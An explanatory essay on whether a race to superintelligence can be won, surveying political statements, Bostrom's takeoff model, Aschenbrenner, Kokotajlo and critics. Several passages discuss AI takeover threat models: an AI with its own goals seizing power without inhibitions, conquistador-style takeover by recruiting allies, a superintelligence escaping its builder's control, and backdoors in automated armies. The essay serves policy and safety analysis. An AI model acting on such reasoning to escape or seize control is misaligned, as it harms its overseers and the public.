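# Can a race to build superintelligence be won, and would coming second be permanent?

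## What winning would mean, and why second place is said to be permanent

In a race to superintelligence, companies and states compete to be the first to build artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. Many politicians, executives and strategists believe that the winner will gain economic and military power that no rival can ever match. A government that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it thinks hurrying is dangerous, so the belief affects policy whether or not it is true.

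US President Donald Trump expressed this belief in September 2026, when a reporter at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He had hedged in July, saying at an event about who should pay for the electricity AI consumes that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period" (IANS, *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI*, 2026).

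Scott Bessent, his Treasury secretary, had gone further a few days earlier. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told a Breitbart News event in Washington, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes both men to disagree with them. 凤凰网's *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, reports that Bessent also conceded that even the vast American defence budget could not protect the country in that case. He had been saying something similar since at least June, when *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his remarks.

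Neither man explained why a lead should last, but Chris Brose did. He is president of Anduril, an American defence company that builds autonomous systems. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) contrasts Brose's view of AI with the Cold War arms race. Thiessen argues that if the Soviet Union pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, the United States could close the gap by building missiles faster. With AI, Brose thinks a country can lose "a lead that is never recoverable", because the leader's technology keeps improving in a way that the follower's older generation cannot match.

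Some who want to win don't claim that second place would be permanent. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat whom Elgan also quotes, fears that a China in the lead would have better weapons, mount more cyberattacks on American industry and threaten American prosperity over the long term. Those are ordinary strategic worries, and a person can have all of them and still expect the United States to catch up.

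### The terms

Official American usage has recently made the vocabulary harder to follow. In September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but his order uses the definition of AI already in the US Code. That definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, including a program that recommends films. The "Super Intelligence Force" on which Bessent sits, described in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), therefore deals with AI in general. So does the US-China dialogue on "superintelligence" that Bessent described in November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*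 (2026).

Researchers use the words more narrowly. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a slightly higher standard, the level of the most competent humans. It cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers say it already exists.

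Superintelligence goes well beyond that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He did not specify how large the gap must be. Rendall and colleagues consider the possibility that it could be as wide as the gap between people and frogs.

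An *intelligence explosion* is rapid progress in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. This loop can run through software alone, if AI systems improve training methods. It can also run through hardware, if they design better chips or help factories make more of them. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in coding agents' work at AI companies.

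The winner would hold what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. It might choose not to use that advantage. If it did, and made its dominance last, the result would be what Bostrom called a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a tyranny, an AI, a democracy, or even a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Bostrom found the idea somewhat attractive because a singleton could solve coordination problems that separate states can't, but he also counted a stable, repressive world regime among the existential risks because nobody could undo it.

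### Three meanings of "winning"

Winning might mean reaching a capability before anyone else, using it to dominate everyone else, or keeping that dominance for good.

Countries that got a powerful technology first have not always gained dominance or kept it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it did not rule the world. Britain industrialised before its rivals and turned its head start into naval and commercial dominance for much of the nineteenth century, but then lost it. Anyone who thinks AI will be different has to explain where it would depart from these cases.

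Trump's slogan is vague enough to cover every sense of winning. In an earlier July interview, reported in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026), he said that whoever is number one will win the race, which is close to a tautology. Brose's claim is more definite, but it concerns a permanent lead in technology, and a country can trail in a technology for a very long time without falling under anyone's rule. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal advantage in one frontier model would become military domination, and objects that this account leaves out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He is criticizing Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who holds that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard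 agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds no argument for why being ahead would make a country dominant.

### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published its best-known version in 2024.)

1. Someone can build superintelligence soon.
2. A small lead becomes a large one.
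3. A large lead converts into military or economic dominance.
4. The dominant party can make its dominance permanent.
5. The winner stays in control of its own system.
6. Rivals cannot stop the leader in time.

Therefore each party must race.

Brose's argument depends mostly on the second premise, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose two developers improve along the same curve, with one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader 2^3, or 8, times as capable.

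But the follower in this example still reaches every level that the leader reached, three months later. For second place to be permanent, either the leader must do something irreversible while it is three months ahead, or the lead in months must grow too, as Brose supposes it will. Copying shrinks the lead. In mid-September Bessent himself told Congress that Chinese firms practise distillation on closed American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs to copy some of their abilities (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). That complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that no one can close the gap.

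An older argument for permanence (premise 4), unrelated to AI, comes from Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the academic study of international relations. He held that the great ancient empires failed to conquer and keep the known world because they lacked the means, and he thought modern weapons, transport and communications had removed that obstacle. Superintelligence would add to those means, above all in surveillance. Whether it would add enough depends on whether the rest of the world has already given in, which is the subject of premise 3.

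Politicians leave control (premise 5) unspoken more often than any other premise. Trump came close to stating it in Ireland when he said that winning would help to address the technology's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, who is in charge of AI at Meta, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Bauschard notices a tension between the premises here. He asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to sweep aside industry, alliances and armies, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. Permanence is in similar tension with premise 6, since a rival that expects permanent subjection has a strong reason to attack first.

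People who think the race has no finish line reject premises 2, 3 and 4, which cover the growth of the lead and its conversion into lasting dominance. Those who think the winner would lose control reject premise 5, and those who think rivals would attack first reject premise 6.

A government can have reason to act on the six premises even if it thinks they are unlikely to all be true. If it gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.7^6, or about 12 per cent. That is a very high risk of a country permanently losing its independence, and defence ministries plan for much less likely things. But governments ought to take the risk of losing control of a superintelligence just as seriously. On these numbers, a superintelligence that would give its builder dominance has a 30 per cent chance of escaping its builder's control, which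 would harm the country in second place as well as the winner.

### Who is racing

The leading companies are mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with Chinese developers behind them. The US and Chinese governments regulate these companies, buy from them and protect them. Some Americans want their government to enter the race itself. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. China's intentions are less clear, but Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

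For a company, coming second is a commercial loss. It may lose customers, staff and eventually its independence, but its shareholders still live under the same laws as the winner's. Both companies are subject to a government with courts and police, which can break up the winner, take over its laboratory or forbid it to train the next model. Premise 6 therefore looks weak within a country, unless the winner's system is powerful enough for the winner to defy the state, or the state takes the winner's side. A government can also impose the same slowdown on every firm, so that none falls behind by being careful.

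States have no authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, so a state that lost the race would have no court to go to. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy.

Events in September 2026 brought the two levels together. On the 12th Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and two of his competitors, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Trump responded in Doonbeg the next day, citing China as his reason for holding back from a slowdown. Companies can use that reason too. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

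### The security dilemma

Even two states that want only to be safe can end up in such a race. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Similarly, when a father buys a heavy off-road car to protect his children in a crash, he makes a collision more dangerous for the neighbours in their small hatchback, so they buy a heavy car too. Both families have then spent a lot of money, neither is safer relative to the other, and pedestrians are worse off.

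The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. AI may well meet both conditions. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair will also find flaws in a rival's software, and a foreign observer cannot tell which use is intended. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is difficult to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A cautious government will therefore tend to assume that its rival is further ahead than it looks.

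The belief that second place is permanent makes this worse. The family with the hatchback can wait a year to see how the neighbours drive and buy a bigger car later, but a government that accepts Brose's account cannot wait, because it may be too late to catch up by the time it knows what its rival intends. Chinese officials can also read Bessent's remarks that nothing else matters once China pulls ahead, and they may conclude the same about the United States pulling ahead.

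## The case that the first to superintelligence gains a lasting advantage

Bostrom set out the original version of this case in a chapter of *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He thought the answer depended mostly on how quickly machine intelligence went from human level to superintelligence, a transition he called the *takeoff*.

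### Takeoff speed and the gap between projects

Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts hours or days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. He compared these durations with the gaps between the superpowers in six twentieth-century technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. The United States put a person into space one month after the Soviet Union, and the Soviets took about five years to match American missiles with several separately aimed warheads. If AI projects are also a few months to a few years apart, a fast takeoff will be over before the second project has begun its own. In a slow takeoff, many projects will advance together, and none is likely to overpower the rest.

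A moderate takeoff may or may not give the leader a lasting advantage. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year. The system takes nine months to reach what Bostrom called the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project that starts six months before its rival reaches superintelligence in month twelve, while the rival reaches the crossover only in month fifteen. Bostrom thought the three months in between would give the leader time to disable its competitors permanently.

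He also offered a simple model of why growth might steepen so sharply. A system improves at a rate equal to the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. Let *I* stand for the system's capability and *c* for the constant effort that people supply, and suppose that recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability rises. Before the system contributes anything, capability grows at the rate *c* × *I*, and Bostrom chose *c* so that it doubles every 18 months. When the system adds its own effort the equation becomes

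d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

After the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 18 months. When the leader reaches the thousandfold mark, a rival six months behind on the same curve would have improved only about fourfold since its own crossover. The equation goes to infinity in month 18, which is physically impossible, and Bostrom meant it only as an illustration. It also assumes that improvements keep getting easier to find, but in most fields researchers find the easy ones first.

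Bostrom knew that followers benefit from copying the leader. He compared them to racing cyclists who ride close behind the leader for shelter from the wind. A cyclist who drops too far back loses that shelter, and a technological laggard might similarly be unable to use the leader's discoveries. AI projects run by people leak secrets, as any company does. But if the frontrunner were itself an AI system, it could keep its secrets better, since it would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

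The AI researcher Paul Christiano was unconvinced. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he argued that new technologies usually spread because an invention is worth more to its owner when many people pay to use it. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea that a start-up could conquer the world, but a much weaker one when applied to the United States or China. Christiano has since agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and then easily win a war.

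### Why a leader might use its advantage

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a country can hold a great advantage and decline to use it. Some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

Bostrom listed reasons why human organisations hold back from seizing power. A state will seldom risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. Leaders feel bound by moral rules and distrust untried, irreversible plans. Conspirators also fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty may then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. And conquering the world in the 1940s would have meant killing people on an almost unthinkable scale.

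An AI pursuing its own goals might have none of these inhibitions, a possibility that takes up much of Bostrom's chapter. For a state, the clearest change is that a first strike could do much less harm. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, without killing or injuring anyone, and thought its leaders would find a first strike much more tempting. They could even believe, perhaps correctly, that they were ending arms races for everyone's benefit.

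### Aschenbrenner's military argument

Ten years later, Aschenbrenner turned this into an argument about the United States and China. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that "those who have [superintelligence] will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

He begins with research. Once AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, the leading country could run billions of them day and night, each smarter than the best human scientist. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a twentieth-century army would have gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

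In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once it rivals the human total, they expect it to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments to speed up least. Progress on many weapons would also be among the slower kinds, because engineers must build and test them.

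Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead does in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but he estimates that its technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. It had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

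Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. But he estimates that a century of progress would happen in a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead is worth about ten years of ordinary progress, and matching the 1991 gap would take a lead of two or three years.

The Gulf War also supports a narrower conclusion than his. The coalition destroyed an army in open desert and then stopped, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. The 2003 invasion removed him quickly, but the Americans then faced a long insurgency. Mateusz, writing about decisive advantage for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, lists Iraq with Vietnam and Afghanistan as wars in which a far stronger United States failed to get the political result it wanted.

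Mateusz adds the more extreme case of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have met most attempts at contact with violence. This example is weaker than it looks, because outsiders have little to gain from subduing the islanders, and an army willing to kill them could quickly take the island. Their main protection is other people's scruples, which wouldn't help against a winner of the race who had none.

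Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would overcome even those. Better sensors could find mobile launchers and the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage the missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He presents these as plausible engineering but doesn't estimate how many warheads would survive.

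If the intelligence explosion is rapid, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones. The leader might not need time to mass-produce new weapons if its first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking.

He does not think the United States' lead is secure. He argued in 2024 that China could build power stations faster and could easily steal the key algorithms, or even the trained models, from badly guarded American laboratories. His argument therefore depends heavily on the security of a few companies, because a rival that steals the leader's model a week after it is finished is only a week behind, however fast AI is progressing.

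### What a lead of six months contains

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and research then becomes ten times faster. If the follower stays six months behind, the gap is equivalent to five years of progress at the old pace. If research becomes a hundred times faster, the gap is equivalent to fifty years.

This arithmetic suggests that a winner could emerge without any sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated that a lead of about thirty years would have let one industrial power conquer all the others. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939, transported back to 1910, would have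 had roughly a 90 per cent chance of beating the rest of the world.

Dividing thirty years by 10 to 100 gives a lead of between three years and about four months, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo therefore estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage. Such a project could use everything that others published while publishing nothing itself, so it wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world.

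(One of his figures is wrong. He imagined the lead narrowing to six months and still being worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at his own speeds six months is worth 5 to 50. It would pass his thirty-year threshold only if progress ran at least sixty times faster.)

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, when each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the first project's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

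Now suppose that the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. Because public research also helps the follower, the leader's advantage grows only a little, and the follower can cover the gap in much less time. If the leader is six months ahead at today's pace of research, and everyone's research speeds up tenfold on the same day, the follower can reach where the leader was that day in about 18 days.

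The size of the lead depends on when each side speeds up. If the follower speeds up six months after the leader, the lead eventually grows to five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If both speed up together, it stays at the original six months' worth. The argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on the leader's speed-up coming mostly from work that others can't use.

Kokotajlo thought a company might still gain a decisive advantage. He thought one that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years probably would. He also expected AI research to speed up more than spying and leaking would, which would make secrets easier to keep than in the past.

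### The conquistadors

Some of the people Kokotajlo argued with assumed that conquering the world requires more power than everyone else combined. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published on the website AI Impacts in 2020, he gave three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and brought down an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men and captured the emperor at what was supposed to be a peaceful meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

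None of them had overwhelming technology. Kokotajlo credits their success to somewhat better weapons, ships and armour, together with better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, but the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like them. In a follow-up talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. An AI, or a state with AI advisers, might likewise start small and succeed without vastly superior weapons.

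Several readers replied that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* gives smallpox and other Old World infections a central role in the European conquest of the Americas, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso's example does support him here, since neither plague nor civil war played a part in the Portuguese victories.

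Another objection is that most of the conquerors were not Spanish. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, drawing on *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, replied that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and were looking for allies against the strongest local power. From the Tlaxcalans' point of view, it was a Mexican war in which they had recruited foreign help. The Spanish then governed through local elites and existing tribute systems, and took a very long time to establish direct control.

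Kokotajlo can accept most of this, since he expects a clever AI to recruit local allies. But it makes the conquests a poor guide to a race between two great powers. Montezuma did not know what the Spanish were or what they wanted, whereas Washington and Beijing have watched each other for decades. Japan faced much better-armed Western fleets in the 1850s, understood the danger and modernised before anyone conquered it. The conquests didn't last for ever, either. The Dutch took Malacca, one of Afonso's most important prizes, from Portugal in 1641, and Spain lost Mexico in 1821.

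Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now wants to slow the race down. "AI 2040", a policy roadmap he co-wrote and discussed on Lawfare's podcast, recommends delaying superintelligence and describes a future in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about their AI research.

### How dominance could become permanent

To stay ahead, a winner has to stop its rivals from catching up, which the United States failed to do with nuclear weapons after 1945. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international agency, but Stalin refused because he expected the Americans and their friends to outvote him.

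A country with superintelligence might be able to make its rivals accept limits on dangerous AI systems. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous systems. A less generous winner could sabotage every foreign programme it found. AI could help it find them by sifting far more surveillance data than human analysts can read.

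The leader might not need force. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power generation before others saw their value, or build huge solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear. It could also use its temporary influence to write international rules in its favour.

The winning regime would still have to survive at home. Dictatorships fall partly because the soldiers, policemen and officials they depend on can change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this dependence. Robot soldiers trained to obey the ruler would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated officials would not plot with his rivals. Rulers also die, and their successors often want something different, but software doesn't age. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Constitutions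 and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy them exactly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could preserve a whole regime in this way.

They also describe *commitment technology*. Two countries could build AI systems that verifiably enforce a treaty between them, and could make the arrangement last indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. A winner could use the same method to bind its own successors.

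Permanent rule requires loyal AI systems, so it becomes possible only after someone has solved the problem of controlling them. Until then, a ruler whose army runs on a million copies of one model risks a hidden flaw that every soldier shares. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders or foreign hackers could seize an automated army through a backdoor, which could make coups more likely.

### Why it might matter who comes first

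Many people who want the United States to win don't want any country to rule the world, but worry that an authoritarian government might, and that nobody could ever remove it. Aschenbrenner makes this argument at length. He writes that past dictatorships were never permanent, but that one with superintelligence could use robot police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection to eliminate almost every historical threat to its rule.

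He says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so wants institutions that can discover and correct their mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on American values being superior. Voters can replace an elected government that makes a terrible decision, but a permanent dictatorship's terrible decision would stand.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and developed the theme in essays published in 2026. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain robust military superiority and then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Mateusz points out that this involves two separate claims, since someone might agree that AI could give the United States a decisive advantage but not that American dominance would be good.

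A loyal robot army that would protect a dictator would also protect an elected president who decided not to leave office, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that liberal democracies could become authoritarian. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, within and between countries. Aschenbrenner also expects anyone who holds superintelligence to be terribly tempted to crush opposition, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will be enough to resist that temptation.

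Fear of a permanent dictatorship is also a reason to want a treaty that prevents anyone from winning the race. Aschenbrenner thinks such a treaty would be too unstable. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI brings total victory, a country that cheated by running a secret programme could gain everything. His case against a treaty, like his case for racing, therefore depends on the disputed claim that a short lead would be decisive.

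A country that lost the race would take little comfort in losing to a democracy rather than an authoritarian state. If the United States came to dominate China, the Chinese would be subject to a government that only Americans could vote out.

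## The case that the race has no finish line

Babic and Wong (2026) call "AI race" a misnomer. They define a two-party race as a contest to be first to something that the two parties can't both enjoy at once, and that neither can easily stop the other from using. A running race ends when somebody crosses the line, and only one runner gets the gold medal. But two countries can both use AI to look for cancer drugs, just as both can have electricity.

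People who take this view expect the competition to go on indefinitely, with leads that are worth having but don't last. In *Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports that Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas.

### Electricity, cars and stealth bombers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a short version of the argument in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He thinks electricity, cars and computers did little to change the balance of power between countries. Thomas Edison, who got rich from electricity, perhaps won that race, but his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota is now as important as Ford. Computers developed in so many steps that it is hard to name a winner, and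 the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

He doesn't discuss steam power, which is a harder case for him, since Britain's head start did bring it decades of dominance.

Alexander thinks people remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or doesn't, and there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys only half a city. When the United States invented stealth bombers, by contrast, its enemies had slightly worse, less stealthy planes. He expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would still have AI, but a worse version.

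But stealth is an awkward example. The US Air Force's first stealth aircraft, the F-117, became operational in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter entered service only in 2017. The F-117 was part of the force that beat Iraq in 1991, which is Aschenbrenner's example of what a technological lead can do. A country can evidently keep a lead for a generation in a technology that comes in degrees, and win a war with it, though the US still couldn't use its lead to dictate to Moscow or Beijing.

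Alexander made an exception for a fast takeoff. In that case, he wrote, an American might go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake up to find that China had fusion power, nanotechnology and starships. Whoever crossed that threshold first would have won. He doubted this would happen, because computing power often limits progress. He also thought the winner would be doomed, since nobody could test and correct a system that went from slightly above human level to godlike powers overnight.

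He therefore accuses many advocates of racing of inconsistency. They say that nobody need worry about alignment (making AI systems do what people want) because AI is just another technology, but also that worrying about alignment would lose the race. If AI is just another technology, a country can survive coming second and copy the winner, and if it isn't, alignment is urgent.

This objection applies to anyone who both fears coming second and expects an overnight jump, but someone can fear coming second without expecting that jump. Kokotajlo described a slower takeoff, lasting years, in which a lead of four months to three years might be enough to dominate the world, and developers would have some time to test their systems. Anyone who holds this position has to explain why rivals wouldn't catch up by copying.

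Alexander also doubted that it would matter much who won. He argued that a ruler with nearly unlimited wealth and no fear of revolt would have no reason to put anyone in a camp, and he thought Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg were all decent enough to let people enjoy the results. He admitted that much depended on the winner not being a sadist. Aschenbrenner worried that nobody could correct a permanent ruler's mistakes, and that concern applies even if the ruler is kind.

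By late 2025 Alexander was putting more weight on who comes first. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the more important someone thinks AI will be, the more important it is that the free world gets it first. But he thought safety rules cost too little to affect the result. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* puts his estimate at no more than 1 to 2 per cent of the cost of training a model.

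### What a lasting win would take

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson apply the argument to military power. The space race had a finish line because one country was going to put a flag on the Moon first. In military AI, each country keeps adding dangerous capabilities, with no point at which the contest is over.

They argue that a leader who speeds up may also speed up its rivals. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it disclosed little about its methods. But the release proved that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. OpenAI had itself overtaken Google by using the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google published in 2017.

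Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills learned on the job, whereas advances in AI spread through published papers and researchers who change employers.

Aschenbrenner could accept all of this. Four months is a short time at the pace of 2024, but he thinks "mere months" might be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

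The commercial advantage of being first may be brief too. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI (a model doesn't become much more useful to one customer because others use it), and they say customers switch easily. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of China, is less consistent. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he says that AI models are becoming interchangeable commodities, but also that China is doing well in a "platform race" to get the world's developers to build on its models. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 derivatives of them. If those developers later find it hard to leave, China will have gained a lasting advantage by spreading its models early, though one closer to Microsoft's with Windows than to world domination.

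Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could lastingly win a military AI race only by permanently disabling its rival. It could conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and then monitor it forever, or threaten annihilation so credibly that the rival submitted for good. They call attacking a peaceful competitor in this way "a moral abomination" and say that politicians who want it should admit it to voters.

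This argument refutes the idea that a country wins just by getting there first, which is what Trump's slogan seems to mean. It doesn't refute Bostrom, because in his scenario the leader uses its three-month lead to disable its competitors. He and the two lawyers agree about what winning would take, but disagree about whether anyone could or would do it. A government that fears coming second fears exactly this attack, and it can't count on the attack being too wicked for a rival to carry out.

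Graylin has a more practical reason to doubt that a leader would attack. He thinks the lead could disappear within weeks or months, so the leader would have to launch an all-out strike with an untested superintelligence. Many leaders would be unwilling to do that, and their lead would go unused, as the American nuclear monopoly did.

If this is right, a frightened government is pursuing the wrong goal. If the United States would never attack China in this way, it has little use for a huge lead and needs only to avoid falling so far behind that China could successfully attack it. Parity would be enough. Bauschard comes close to saying this when he writes that democracies should keep enough capability to deter aggression and defend themselves. Unlike a lead, parity is something both countries can have at once. But neither can measure the other's progress well, so each will want a margin for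 error, which the other will see as a lead.

### How quickly organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI capabilities.

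Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't think trials must always take that long, and want to know, for instance, what prevents researchers from doing more testing by computer simulation. Even with a better model, though, someone still has to change the rules.

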